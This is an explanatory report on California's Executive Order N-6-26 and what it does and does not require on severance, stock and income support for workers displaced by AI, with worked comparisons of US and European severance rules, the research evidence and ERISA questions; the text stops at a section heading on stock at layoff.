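# Severance, income support and company stock for workers displaced by AI: the ideas in California's Executive Order N-6-26

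## What does Executive Order N-6-26 ask California's agencies to do?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-6-26*, a written instruction to the agencies under him, on 21 May 2026. It addresses how artificial intelligence may affect jobs in the state. Most of its fourteen numbered paragraphs assign a named agency a study, a plan or another task, often with a deadline. One study covers support for people who lose their jobs, including severance pay and company stock. Some news reports took this to mean that California could make companies give shares to the people they lay off.

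The order commissions studies. It creates no payments, gives workers no new rights and puts no duties on private employers.

### What a governor can do by executive order

An executive order is a formal written directive in which the governor guides subordinate officers in enforcing the law, according to a 1980 definition that the California Attorney General repeated in *Opinion No. 92-804* (1992). The California Department of Technology calls such orders "policy directives to state agencies". The governor's power to issue them comes from the duty to see that officials carry out the laws faithfully, and it does not extend to legislating. The 1980 opinion held that a governor cannot amend a statute or qualify how it operates, by executive order or otherwise.

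Most of what a laid-off worker would care about is still up to the Legislature. *Improving Legislative Oversight of Emergency Authorities* (2025), a report from the Legislature's policy advisers at the Legislative Analyst's Office, lists enacting laws, appropriating funds and levying taxes as the Legislature's core powers. Requiring private companies to pay severance would take a new law, as would raising unemployment benefits or taxing AI companies to fund the increase.

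The one large exception is a state of emergency. Under the California Emergency Services Act of 1970, a governor who has proclaimed one can suspend regulatory statutes, temporarily make or amend law, and spend any available state money on the response. In March 2023, Newsom issued an executive order that waived statutory rules so that people put out of work by severe winter storms could get unemployment benefits more easily, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. An executive order can therefore change what a jobless Californian receives if the governor has proclaimed an emergency. Newsom proclaimed no emergency over AI, and for N-6-26 he cited only the general authority that the state's constitution and statutes give a governor.

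In the order's last sentence, Newsom wrote that he did not intend the order to give anyone "rights or benefits, substantive or procedural", that a court could enforce against the state, its agencies, its officers and employees, or "any other person". A worker therefore cannot use the order to sue for a substantive benefit such as a severance payment, or over a procedural failure such as an agency finishing its study late or leaving half of it out. The words "any other person" also cover private employers.

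Law firms that advise employers read the text the same way. Duane Morris' *California State Agencies Ordered to Study the Impact of AI in Employment* (2026) told clients that they had no new legal obligations, though the studies would probably inform later legislation. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Aims to Soften AI's Impact on Workers* (2026) said that whether any mandate follows depends on what the agencies recommend and what lawmakers then do with it. According to Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026), the order "does not have the force of law". That is right for companies and workers but a little too strong for the agencies, because their heads answer to the governor and he has told them what to do. Littler, another employment firm, wrote of "mitigation obligations (such as required severance and upskilling)",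 but no paragraph of the order requires severance.

### The week of the Meta layoffs

Newsom signed the order one day after Meta, the owner of Facebook, laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff. The company had told employees about the cut in April. In an internal memo quoted in OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026), Janelle Gale, its chief people officer, said Meta wanted to run more efficiently and to "offset the other investments we're making". Meta also dropped plans to fill 6,000 open jobs.

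Those other investments were largely in AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce as Mark Zuckerberg warns*, reported that Meta expected AI to push its capital spending to between $125 billion and $145 billion in 2026, up from $72 billion the year before. Its business was still growing, with first-quarter revenue 33% higher than a year earlier. Meta also planned to move another 7,000 employees into AI-focused roles. On this account, 8,000 people lost their jobs because Meta wanted the money for AI, not because software took over their work. Anyone writing a rule to compensate workers "displaced by AI" would have to decide whether to cover them.

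Like Meta, the networking equipment maker Cisco and the payments company Block had recently cited AI after laying off thousands of workers, according to CalMatters, a news organisation that covers California politics. AFP's *California governor orders a plan to cope with AI job upheaval* (2026) reported that the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas had counted more than 52,000 job cuts in the US technology sector in the first three months of the year. AFP added that some industry watchers think companies use AI as a pretext for ordinary cost-cutting.

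Newsom also had political reasons to act. CalMatters reported that union leaders had pledged in February not to support a Newsom presidential campaign in 2028 unless he protected workers from AI. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the order but added that "it's not enough to just study the issue".

### Displaced workers, severance and equity

The order does not define "displaced workers". The phrase ordinarily means people who lose a job because their employer no longer needs the work they do, rather than people fired for misconduct. For its statistics, the federal government uses a more exact definition, which covers people aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position or shift.

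By that test, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) put the number of displaced workers in the United States at 7.4 million for 2023 to 2025, up from 6.3 million for 2021 to 2023. Some 3.3 million of them had held their job for at least three years. About two-thirds of these longer-serving workers had a job again by January 2026, but among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, only 49% earned as much as before or more, compared with 62% in the survey two years earlier. The survey does not list AI as a reason for losing a job. "Position or shift abolished" was the reason that 44% of the longer-serving workers gave. Someone whose tasks are now done by software would most likely appear in that category, along with people who lost their jobs in an ordinary reorganisation.

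Four other terms recur whenever people discuss what such workers should get.

Severance is money or other compensation that an employer gives a worker because the job has ended. It is separate from wages the worker has already earned.

Equity is an ownership stake in a company, held as shares or as a right to receive or buy them. Technology companies commonly pay workers partly in stock, which they hand over in stages. Promised stock vests when it becomes the worker's own. Suppose a company promises an engineer 400 shares, with a quarter vesting at the end of each of the next four years. If it lays the engineer off after eighteen months, 100 shares have vested. The engineer normally loses the other 300, unless the contract or severance offer provides otherwise.

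Unemployment insurance is a public benefit funded by a tax on employers' payrolls. California's Employment Development Department (EDD) pays it weekly, for a limited time, to people who are out of work through no fault of their own. Newsom has criticised this arrangement, and AFP quoted him as saying that "you cannot continue to have a payroll tax system that taxes jobs" and at the same time subsidises automation. The order contains nothing about payroll taxes.

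### The paragraphs about money

Four of the order's assignments concern money for workers or from AI companies. Some deadlines are calendar dates, and others are counted from the signing on 21 May 2026. The 90-day period ended on 19 August and the 180-day period on 17 November.

| Paragraph | Who must act | What the governor asked for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Labor and Workforce Development Agency | A review of support for displaced workers, including severance, stock and subsidised jobs, with any recommendations and, where practicable, a comparison with other countries | 17 November 2026 |
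| 3(b) | Labor and Workforce Development Agency | A plan to make Work Sharing and similar programmes better known and to enrol more people | 17 November 2026 |
| 9 | Government Operations Agency | Options for steering AI towards the public good, possibly with part of AI companies' revenue | 15 October 2026 |
| 10 | Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development, with its Office of the Small Business Advocate | An evaluation of worker ownership, and support for it where appropriate | None |

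The talk about severance and shares comes from paragraph 3(a), which gives the Labor and Workforce Development Agency (the Labor Agency) 180 days to review the policies and practices that serve as a safety net for displaced workers. The review must cover "severance and other forms of compensation such as stock or other forms of equity".

The paragraph containing the assignment covers displaced workers in general and does not mention AI. The order's long preamble mentions AI often, and one passage there discusses sharing economic gains with workers in industries that AI affects. But the assignment covers a warehouse clerk whose employer moves to Nevada as well as a translator whose employer has switched to software. If the Labor Agency proposed a rule for every layoff, nobody would have to prove why a particular job disappeared, whereas a rule for AI layoffs alone would need some way to distinguish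 them from other layoffs.

Much else in 3(a) is open. "Policies and practices" can mean statutes, union contracts or what generous companies choose to do. Newsom asked for "any recommendations for incorporating such policies" but did not specify whether they should go into a law, a state programme or voluntary guidance. The word "any" leaves the agency free to recommend nothing. It is also unclear what stock has to do with a safety net. It could mean letting laid-off employees keep shares that had not yet vested, or giving shares to people who never had any, and these two ideas differ greatly in cost and legal difficulty.

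The same paragraph asks for a review of subsidised employment, meaning temporary jobs whose wages the government pays in whole or in part. Newsom named "CalWORKs/JobsNOW" as the example. CalWORKs is California's cash-aid programme for low-income families with children, and JobsNOW is a scheme run by San Francisco's Human Services Agency (SFHSA). According to SFHSA's *JobsNOW! for Job Seekers*, the city will subsidise a participant's salary for up to six months once an employer hires them. Participants must live in San Francisco and already receive public benefits such as CalWORKs or food assistance, according to the agency's April 2026 flyer, SFHSA's *JobsNOW!* (2026). A programmer who leaves Meta with savings and a severance cheque, and who draws none of those benefits, does not qualify. Enlarging the scheme would not help people like that unless the state also changed who is eligible.

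The governor's press office overstated what the order asks for. *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (Office of Governor Newsom, 2026) listed "severance standards" and "universal basic capital concepts" among the policies the state would explore, but neither phrase is in the order. A standard suggests a minimum that employers must meet, whereas 3(a) asks for a review of severance. Universal basic capital is the idea that every resident should own a stake in income-producing assets, and no paragraph in the order goes that far.

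Paragraph 3(b) concerns Work Sharing, an existing programme. An employer cuts the hours and wages of a group of workers by 10 to 60 percent instead of laying some of them off, and EDD pays those workers part of an unemployment benefit. The cut must affect at least two employees and at least 10 percent of the workforce or of one department. Newsom calls programmes of this kind underused in the preamble, and he asked the Labor Agency for a plan to raise awareness and enrolment. He did not ask for a higher benefit or looser conditions. For AI layoffs, the conditions may matter more than publicity, because EDD offers Work Sharing as a temporary measure to businesses whose production or services have fallen. The programme is a poor fit for a company in Meta's position, with revenue up by a third and no plan to restore the jobs.

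Paragraph 9 requires the Government Operations Agency to consult academics at the University of California and Stanford, along with the private sector, and then give the governor options for changing the incentives that shape AI development. Newsom's suggested options include reserving computing power for research in the public interest, and voluntary or mandatory programmes that would direct a portion of AI companies' revenue to "beneficial deployments of AI" that the market would not otherwise fund. The word "mandatory" appears nowhere else in the order. The preamble gives examples of what such uses might serve, including AI safety, cleaner air and water, and better government services. The revenue would therefore go to AI projects, and nothing in paragraph 9 directs any of it to people who have lost their jobs. If the state wanted to collect the money as a tax, the Legislature would have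 to pass one.

Paragraph 10 comes closest to what the press office said about capital. Newsom told the business-development office and its small-business arm to look at ways of expanding worker ownership, so that employees build wealth as productivity rises. The two offices are to examine regulations that hinder employee-owned companies, and the help that other states give to people who start such companies or convert existing ones. The paragraph sets no deadline and does not require a report. It also concerns people who have jobs, since an employee-owner holds a stake in the firm that employs her. Newsom did not ask either office to examine what happens to that stake if the firm lets her go.

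### The rest of the order, and the notice that employers already owe

The other assignments are mostly about information and training. The agencies had to review the academic research on AI and employment by 19 August. By 15 October, they had to study how unions bargain over new technology and check the state's training programmes. They also had to collect businesses' accounts of how technology affects their hiring twice a year until the end of 2027. EDD had to build a public dashboard on AI and jobs, and *California becomes the first state to launch a tool monitoring AI* (Meberg, 2026) reports that the state launched it in June. Other paragraphs of the order cover volunteer service and training for the unemployed, regions with high unemployment, AI in small businesses, universities, a single website for social services, and the results of a public consultation on AI.

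Paragraph 2 of the order gave the Labor Agency until 17 November to recommend changes to Cal-WARN, the state's law on advance notice of mass layoffs. Newsom wants the law to give early warning of industry trends.

According to EDD's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN)*, Cal-WARN applies to an establishment that has, or had in the past twelve months, 75 or more full-time and part-time employees. An employer that plans to lay off 50 or more of them within 30 days must give written notice at least 60 days ahead. The employer must also give this notice for a closure, or a move of 100 miles or more, however few people it affects. The notice goes to the workers, EDD, the local workforce board and the area's chief elected officials. The federal WARN law is weaker in some respects. It covers only employers with at least 100 full-time employees, and a layoff of fewer than 500 people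 requires notice only if it includes at least a third of the site's full-time staff.

Meta's filings are an example of how the rule works. WARNTracker, a website that collects these notices, lists six from Meta for California dated 22 May 2026, the day after Newsom signed the order. They cover 3,270 jobs, including 2,212 in Menlo Park, where Meta has its headquarters. The jobs were to end on 22 July, 61 days later. The Miami Herald's *Meta to slash thousands more Bay Area jobs* (2026) adds that Meta described the Menlo Park and Sunnyvale cuts as permanent, and that anyone who found another job inside the company before the separation date could stay.

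Some layoffs fall below the thresholds. For example, an employer that lays off 45 people in March and another 45 in May, without closing a site, does not have to file a notice. Employers that do file must give job titles, numbers, dates and, since 2026, details of the help available to the workers, but EDD's list of required contents does not include the reason for the layoff. Under current law, the state can therefore use the notices to see how many jobs a company is cutting and where, but not whether AI is a cause.

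It is uncertain how much the notice helps workers. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' national survey, about 45% of the longer-serving displaced workers had received written notice. Of those, 67% had work again by January 2026, compared with 65% of those who had received none, a difference that is not statistically significant. The comparison is rough because employers that give notice differ from those that do not, and it does not include the value to a household of two more months of wages.

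An employer that gives the full 60 days' notice owes its workers nothing further under Cal-WARN, however long they have worked there. An employer that fails to give proper notice can owe each worker back pay for the period of the violation, up to 60 days or half the number of days the person worked there, whichever is less. It can also owe medical costs that the company's health plan would have covered, and the state can add a civil penalty of $500 a day.

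## What severance are laid-off workers owed, and what could a new rule add?

Neither federal nor California law requires private employers to pay severance. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on wages and hours, does not require it, and neither does California's Labor Code. The US Department of Labor's *Severance Pay* describes severance as "a matter of agreement" between employer and employee.

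Suppose a 40-year-old support analyst earns $104,000 a year, or $2,000 a week. She has worked for the same California company for eight years and loses her job along with 99 colleagues. If the company gave 60 days' notice and had promised no severance, it owes her only the wages and unused holiday she has already earned.

### What employers pay by contract or custom

Many unionised employers owe severance under their collective agreements, according to SHRM, the professional association for human-resources managers. An individual contract or a written company plan can also require an employer to pay it. Otherwise, the company decides whether to offer severance and how much.

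Offers usually rise with length of service, commonly by one or two weeks' pay per year. Large technology companies have often paid more. When Meta laid off 11,000 people in November 2022, Mark Zuckerberg told staff that those laid off in the United States would get 16 weeks of base pay plus two weeks for every year of service. On those terms, the analyst would receive 16 + (2 × 8) = 32 weeks' pay, or $64,000.

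Employers generally make severance conditional on a release, a signed promise not to sue over matters such as discrimination or wrongful dismissal. California's Labor Code bars employers from demanding a release in return for wages they already owe. They can demand one in return for severance because the worker was not already entitled to it.

Federal law protects workers aged 40 and older from age discrimination, and the analyst's release of such claims binds her only if the company follows the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act. In a group layoff, the company must give her 45 days to consider the offer and seven days to change her mind after signing. It must also tell her the job titles and ages of the people it selected and of those it kept. The Act doesn't give these protections to workers under 40. New York may go further. Its legislature has passed a No Severance Ultimatums Act, which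 would impose new procedures on any employer seeking a release. In *New York Legislature Advances New Restrictions on Severance Agreements*, Littler expected the bill to reach Governor Kathy Hochul before the end of 2026.

### What employers owe for missed notice

An employer that skips the 60-day Cal-WARN notice owes its laid-off workers back pay and the value of their lost benefits. California Labor Code section 1402 sets back pay at the worker's final rate or her average rate over the last three years, whichever is higher.

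An employer that gave the analyst no notice would owe her about $17,143 before benefits, which is 60 calendar days (60 ÷ 7 = 8.57 weeks) of pay at $2,000 a week. This counts only the working days within the 60 days, which is how the federal appeals court for California read the federal WARN law in *Burns v. Stone Forest Industries* (1998). If a court awarded 60 full days of pay under California's statute, she would get twelve five-day weeks of pay, or $24,000.

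An employer that gives some of the required notice owes less than one that gives none. CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce, gives the example of an employer that provides 20 days' notice and is therefore liable for 40 days. For the analyst, that would be about $11,429.

The employer can also deduct wages it paid during the violation, and any "voluntary and unconditional payments" that it had no legal obligation to make. A company that offers severance only to people who sign a release has attached a condition, so under the statute's wording, it should not be able to deduct that severance from what it owes for missed notice. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to announce the layoff and keep people on the payroll for 60 days, whether or not there is work for them.

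Senate Bill 951, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, after the order, amends Cal-WARN to require extra disclosures when AI or other automation causes a layoff. It does not change the notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

### New Jersey and Maine

New Jersey is the obvious American model for the safety-net review. Its legislature rewrote the state's layoff law in January 2020, after Toys "R" Us, a retailer based there, closed its American stores and laid off about 33,000 people without severance. The changes took effect on 10 April 2023. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the law now requires severance even from employers that give timely notice, and it applies to companies with at least 100 employees nationwide, including part-timers.

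Such an employer must pay severance when it lays off 50 or more workers. Each worker gets one week's pay for every year of employment, with no limit on the number of years counted. New Jersey also requires 90 days' notice, and an employer that gives less owes each worker another four weeks' pay, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). The analyst would get 8 × $2,000 = $16,000 with full notice and 12 × $2,000 = $24,000 without it.

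If a union contract or company plan also provides severance, the worker receives only the larger of that amount and the statutory payment, as Jones Day (2023), another law firm, notes. She cannot waive the statutory payment without approval from a court or the state's labour commissioner.

Suppose California copied all this and the analyst worked for a company with terms like Meta's in 2022. Her package would still be $64,000, since that exceeds the $16,000 minimum. But she could refuse to sign the release and still leave with $16,000, instead of nothing as she would today. A minimum would mostly improve the bargaining position of workers at generous companies, while the extra cash would go to people whose employers now offer little or no severance.

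Under Maine's older law, an employer owes workers a week's pay per year of service when it closes a workplace that has employed 100 or more people, or moves the operation far away. Workers need at least three years' service to qualify, and the employer doesn't owe the statutory payment if a contract already covers severance. If the analyst's whole workplace closed, she would get $16,000 under Maine's formula, the same as under New Jersey's.

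### European formulas

In Britain, anyone with two years' service who loses a job through redundancy is owed a statutory payment, even if there is no mass layoff. Redundancy means that the employer needs fewer people to do that kind of work. The payment is half a week's pay for each full year worked under the age of 22, one week's pay for each full year from 22 to 40, and a week and a half's pay for each full year from 41. Only the last 20 years of service count, and since 6 April 2026 a week's pay has been capped at £751 for this calculation.

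That ceiling greatly reduces a professional's payment. The analyst earns about £1,500 a week at $1.33 to the pound, so the formula counts only about half her salary. She gets 8 × £751 = £6,008, or around $8,000. The cap keeps costs down and gives lower earners more relative to their pay. In a state where many of the workers worried about AI earn six-figure salaries, where to set the cap would be one of the main choices in drafting a law.

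Spain requires more severance. A company that dismisses people for economic, technical, organisational or production reasons owes 20 days' pay per year of service, up to twelve months' pay. Spanish law counts a change in the "means or instruments of production" as a technical reason, so replacing staff with software can qualify. The analyst's daily pay is $104,000 ÷ 365 = $284.93, so for eight years of service she would be owed 8 × 20 × $284.93, or $45,589. The employer cannot be certain of owing only that amount, because a court could reject its reason for the layoff. The rate could then rise to 33 days' pay per year of service, up to 24 months' pay, which would give her $75,222.

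Germany sets no fixed severance rate for mass layoffs. The company negotiates a social plan with its works council, a body elected by the employees, to compensate them for what they lose. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration board can impose a plan after weighing the workers' losses against what the company can afford. When a company is only cutting staff, the council can force a plan only if the cut is large enough. In a plant of 500 or more people, that means at least 10% of them and no fewer than 60. A workplace without a works council gets no social plan.

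Negotiators often start from half a month's pay per year of service. Germany's dismissal law sets the same amount for workers who accept an employer's offer of compensation by not suing. At that rate the analyst would receive 8 × 0.5 × $8,667 = $34,667. A strong union at a profitable company might get considerably more, and an employer close to insolvency might pay less. California has no equivalent of the works council, so workers in non-unionised workplaces would have nobody to bargain for them.

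In Austria, for jobs that began in 2003 or later, employers pay into a severance account in the worker's name instead of making a payment at layoff. They contribute 1.53% of monthly wages, starting in the second month of the job. The worker keeps the account when she changes jobs. If an employer dismisses her after at least three years of contributions, she can withdraw the money. If she resigns, she keeps the balance, but it stays invested.

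Over eight years, the analyst's employer would have paid into her account for 95 months. At constant pay, the contributions would total 95 × 1.53% × $8,667 = $12,597, before investment returns and fees. The old Austrian system, which still covers jobs that began before 2003, would give her three months' pay, or $26,000. She gets less under the accounts because they pay every worker, including those who leave by choice.

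| Rule | Calculation for the analyst | Limit | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 60 days' notice | No severance due | n/a | $0 |
| California, no notice | 60 ÷ 7 × $2,000 in back pay | 60 days | $17,143 |
| New Jersey, 90 days' notice | 8 × $2,000 | None | $16,000 |
| New Jersey, short notice | (8 + 4) × $2,000 | None | $24,000 |
| Maine, if her workplace closes | 8 × $2,000 | None | $16,000 |
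| United Kingdom | 8 × £751 | £751 a week, 20 years | £6,008 (about $8,000) |
| Spain | 8 × 20 × $284.93 | 12 months' pay | $45,589 |
| Germany, at the customary rate | 8 × 0.5 × $8,667 | Open to negotiation | $34,667 |
| Austria, severance account | 95 × 1.53% × $8,667 | Account balance | $12,597 plus returns |

These figures count only what the employer pays because the job has ended. They exclude public benefits, which are generally larger and last longer in Europe than in California, and wages during notice.

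### Does severance help the people who get it?

The best evidence comes from Austria's old system, under which employers owed two months' salary to workers they dismissed after at least three years' service, and nothing to those with less. Card, Chetty and Weber (2007), in *Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior*, used the records of more than half a million Austrians who had lost jobs to compare those just above the three-year line with those just below it. The two groups should have been much alike apart from the severance, provided that employers did not rush to dismiss people just before they qualified. The numbers of layoffs on either side of the line gave no sign of such a rush.

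Severance lowered the rate at which people found work by 8% to 12%, which employers' groups could fairly cite against it. But a lump sum doesn't reward staying unemployed, because the worker keeps the money even if she starts a new job right away. Two extra months' pay is a small sum over a lifetime, so it should hardly change the job search of someone who has good savings or can borrow. The slower return to work therefore suggests that, without severance, many people hurry back because they are short of cash.

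Norway provides a similar test because some workers there qualify for severance if they lose a job after turning 50 but not before. Basten, Fagereng and Telle (2014), in *Cash-on-Hand and the Duration of Job Search*, found that a payment worth 1.2 months' earnings reduced the share of people back in work after a year by six percentage points. The effect was weaker among wealthier people, as one would expect if the payment mattered because people were short of cash.

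Card, Chetty and Weber found that the extra time to search led to little or no improvement in the jobs people eventually took. This weakens one common argument for severance, that it lets a displaced worker hold out for a position that uses her skills. Severance can still be justified as insurance, because it spares her from borrowing at high interest or selling her car while she looks. Two months' pay for the analyst is about $17,300, close to the $16,000 she would get under New Jersey's formula, so the Austrian results concern a payment of about the right size. But they come from before 2003, when few people were looking for work in occupations that software was taking over.

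### Does mandatory severance discourage hiring?

The objection is that a company will think harder before hiring people if dismissing them costs more. Laying off a hundred workers with the analyst's pay and service would cost a New Jersey employer $1.6 million in severance, when it might already be short of money.

Lazear (1990) argued in *Job Security Provisions and Employment* that, in theory, severance need not affect employment. Employers can offset the expected expense by paying slightly lower wages, which workers should accept because severance insures them against job loss. In practice, minimum wages, union contracts and workers' need for cash limit how far wages can fall. Comparing 22 countries over 29 years, Lazear estimated that requiring three months' severance for people with ten years' service would reduce the share of the population in work by about 1%. Addison, Teixeira and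 Grosso (2000) later reworked the data and concluded that this result was not robust. Countries that adopt severance laws differ in too many other ways for such a comparison to establish how the laws affect employment.

Studies of single reforms are more convincing. In 1990 Italy made firms with fewer than 15 employees pay compensation for unfair dismissals, while the rules for larger firms stayed the same. Kugler and Pica (2008), in *Effects of Employment Protection on Worker and Job Flows*, found that hiring in small firms fell by about 13% relative to larger ones and departures by about 15%. This benefits people who already have jobs but hurts those looking for work, including workers who were recently laid off.

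*The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) estimates that state employment rates fell by 0.8% to 1.7% because US state courts began to let workers sue over broken implied promises of job security. It finds no robust effect from two other legal doctrines that protected workers against dismissal. A severance formula should do less harm than the right to sue over implied promises, because an employer can easily budget for a week's pay per year of service but cannot know in advance what a lawsuit will cost.

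A law like New Jersey's is also narrower than the one Lazear had in mind. It gives ten weeks' pay after ten years' service, fairly close to his three months, but only when a larger employer lays off at least 50 people. Paying one week's pay per year of service to everyone who left a job would cost 1 ÷ 52, or 1.9%, of wages. If one job in ten ended in a qualifying layoff, the average cost would be about 0.2% of wages. That might still affect a company with thin margins and a history of frequent layoffs, but it is unlikely to change hiring much across California.

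Because the payment grows with service, the analyst's employer would owe only $2,000 to a new colleague it laid off after one year. This limits the effect on entry-level hiring, where many people fear AI will do the most damage. But it also gives a company choosing whom to lay off a reason to pick its newest staff.

Austria's accounts remove that incentive, since the employer has already paid and owes nothing more on dismissal. Workers can also resign without losing their severance, unlike under the old system. *Job Mobility and Creative Destruction* (Kettemann, Kramarz and Zweimüller, 2017) compared workers hired before and after the change and found that those with accounts moved to new employers more often. But workers probably fund much of the accounts themselves. After Colombia introduced severance savings accounts in 1990, employers passed on around 80% of the contributions through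 lower wages, according to Kugler's *Wage-Shifting Effects of Severance Payments Savings Accounts in Colombia* (2005). And because a layoff adds nothing to what employers owe, the accounts don't discourage layoffs.

### The federal limit on state severance laws

A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), could block a California severance law. ERISA governs private employers' pension and benefit plans. Congress wanted companies with staff in many states to be able to run their plans under one set of rules, so ERISA overrides, or pre-empts, state laws that "relate to" an employee benefit plan. A company's severance programme can count as one of these plans.

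The Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Fort Halifax Packing Company v. Coyne* (1987) that ERISA did not override Maine's severance statute. The company had closed a poultry-processing plant in Winslow, Maine, in 1981, and the state sued to collect the severance that the statute required.

Justice William Brennan's majority opinion distinguished between a benefit and a plan. ERISA overrides state laws about plans. Maine's law required one payment, calculated by a simple formula and triggered by a single event that might never happen. An employer needed no ongoing administrative scheme to make that payment, so the company had no plan for the state to interfere with. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that a state could now escape ERISA simply by dictating the form in which employers paid a benefit.

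New Jersey's law goes further than Maine's, because a large employer may have several qualifying layoffs in a few years and need a standing procedure for them. In August 2020, the ERISA Industry Committee, which represents large employers on benefits policy, sued the state's labour commissioner, asking a federal court to declare the law pre-empted and block its enforcement (Wille, *New Jersey's First-in-Nation Severance Mandate Draws ERISA Suit*).

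The court never decided the question. On 6 April 2023, four days before New Jersey's law took effect, it denied the committee's motion for judgment because the committee lacked standing, meaning it was not entitled to bring the case. The ERISA Industry Committee (2023) complained the next day that the ruling had "failed to address the ERISA preemption issues". An employer with a suitable case could still raise the ERISA argument. Workers are now using the law. In January 2026 a federal court refused to dismiss claims that bus drivers had brought against an investment firm, one of its funds and individual board members. According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), the court found that the drivers had alleged enough to treat all the defendants as "employers", because the state's definition includes owners and the people who decide on a mass layoff.

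The risk would depend on how California wrote its law. A fixed payment for every worker in every mass layoff would be closest to the one in *Fort Halifax*. A payment only for people displaced by AI would be harder to defend if the employer had to judge, worker by worker, whether AI was the reason. In *Bogue v. Ampex* (1992), the federal appeals court for California found that a severance programme was an ERISA plan because someone had to decide whether each employee had been offered a "substantially equivalent" job. Deciding why each position disappeared looks similar. The state could reduce the risk by giving that decision to a public agency or by covering all mass layoffs.

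New Jersey's rule that a worker gets the greater of the statutory and company amounts may also cause trouble, because applying it requires interpreting the company's plan. In June 2025 the federal appeals court for part of New England ruled against a former Santander employee who said the bank had dismissed her to avoid paying severance. Foley & Lardner's *First Circuit Concludes Employee's Wrongful Termination, Other State Law Claims are Preempted* explained that an employee cannot bring state-law claims that require a court to interpret an ERISA plan. The case did not involve a state severance mandate, and the decision does not bind courts in California, but it is a reason to keep the statutory payment separate from any severance the company has promised.

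Austrian-style severance accounts raise a different difficulty. If California required each employer to set up and manage them, it would be requiring something that looks very much like a benefit plan. A state-run fund would have a better chance in court. In 2021 the federal appeals court for California upheld CalSavers, the state's retirement savings programme for workers whose employers don't offer one, because the state, not employers, had established it. That precedent is incomplete, since employers contribute no money to CalSavers and have only the small task of forwarding their workers' contributions.

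### Bills written for AI layoffs

Lawmakers in several states have introduced bills on layoffs caused by AI. MultiState's August 2026 survey of state legislation, *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*, covers none that would require severance based on length of service. Most of the bills deal with studies or disclosure. The closest provision to severance in the recent bills is a period of guaranteed wages.

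The New York State Senate's *Automation displacement protection act* (2025) would apply to businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state. An employer would have to give 90 days' notice before AI or other automation displaces 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever is less. During a 90-day "transition employment period", it would have to offer each worker continued employment or equivalent wages, or pay for an approved retraining course.

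For the analyst, 90 days' wages come to 90 ÷ 7 × $2,000, or about $25,714. That is more than New Jersey's severance, but it need not come on top of her regular pay. The transition period starts on the date of the notice and runs alongside the notice period. An employer that gave 90 days' notice and kept her working until the end would have met both requirements and would owe her nothing when she left, however long she had worked there. The bill also lets the employer offer retraining instead of wages, and does not require it to pay people while they train.

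The bill's 90 days begin with the notice, so they arguably never begin if an employer gives none. That employer would then owe each worker up to 60 days' back pay and benefits, no more than Cal-WARN already provides. The stronger deterrents are a civil penalty of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations and the loss of state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years. The companion bill, listed as the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A9533A* (2026), was still in committee in May 2026.

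A similar proposal, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4576* (2026), calls for notice and a transitional employment period for workers displaced by AI. MultiState describes the period as 90 days with continued wages and access to retraining. A pending New Jersey bill would instead add 26 weeks of unemployment benefits for people displaced by AI, on top of the severance the state already requires in large layoffs.

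Members of Congress have also not addressed severance. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 that expressly address AI's effects on jobs, and found that they are mainly meant to improve data and support training. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed doubling the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The public insurance system would pay for the extension, rather than the company that made the cuts.

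Most supporters of compulsory severance have not tied it to AI. United for Respect, a group that campaigns for retail workers, wants New York to require severance in every mass layoff by a private employer. It argues that companies should pay before laid-off workers have to turn to the state's unemployment system. Such a rule would cover the analyst whether her employer had replaced her with software, moved her job to Texas or run out of customers.

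## Could companies be required to give laid-off workers stock?

In May 2026 the Ukrainian outlet Minfin reported that companies could have to give displaced workers a share of their stock. Searches in Ukrainian, Russian and English do not turn up the article, so the claim can be checked but not how Minfin worded or qualified it. The claim is wrong as a description of Newsom's order, though it could come true if California's Legislature one day passed such a law. The word "stock" appears once in the text the state published, in a request that the Labor Agency review what displaced workers receive and make any recommendations.

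Reporters closer to Sacramento also struggled to describe that request. CalMatters' *After AI layoffs, Newsom orders state government to find ways to ease* (2026), as republished by the San Diego broadcaster KPBS, said the order "calls for" more job training and "stock compensation", which sounds like a demand that companies hand out shares. CalMatters (2026) later changed the wording to "calls for the study of", which is accurate. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Targets AI Job Displacement in Seeking Agency Proposals* (2026) was more careful, reporting that agencies would recommend policies "potentially including severance pay".

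Some law firms also wrote about requirements. Barnes & Thornburg told employers that the order directs agencies to "consider required severance, equity, and job training", and called this a sharp departure from California's practice of leaving severance to private bargaining. The firm added the word "required", which is a reasonable guess at what the Labor Agency would look at, since a review of severance policies could hardly leave out New Jersey's mandate. But the firm also said employers had no immediate new obligations. The Littler article that mentioned "required severance", *California Executive Order Focuses on Worker Protections for Disruption Caused by AI* by Rosenquist, MacDonald and colleagues, likewise described the order as not binding. CDF Labor Law's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order To Confront Economic Impacts of AI* (2026) rightly listed stock among the "potential legislative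 changes" that employers should watch for.

A stock requirement would therefore need a new statute.

### What happens to stock at a layoff today

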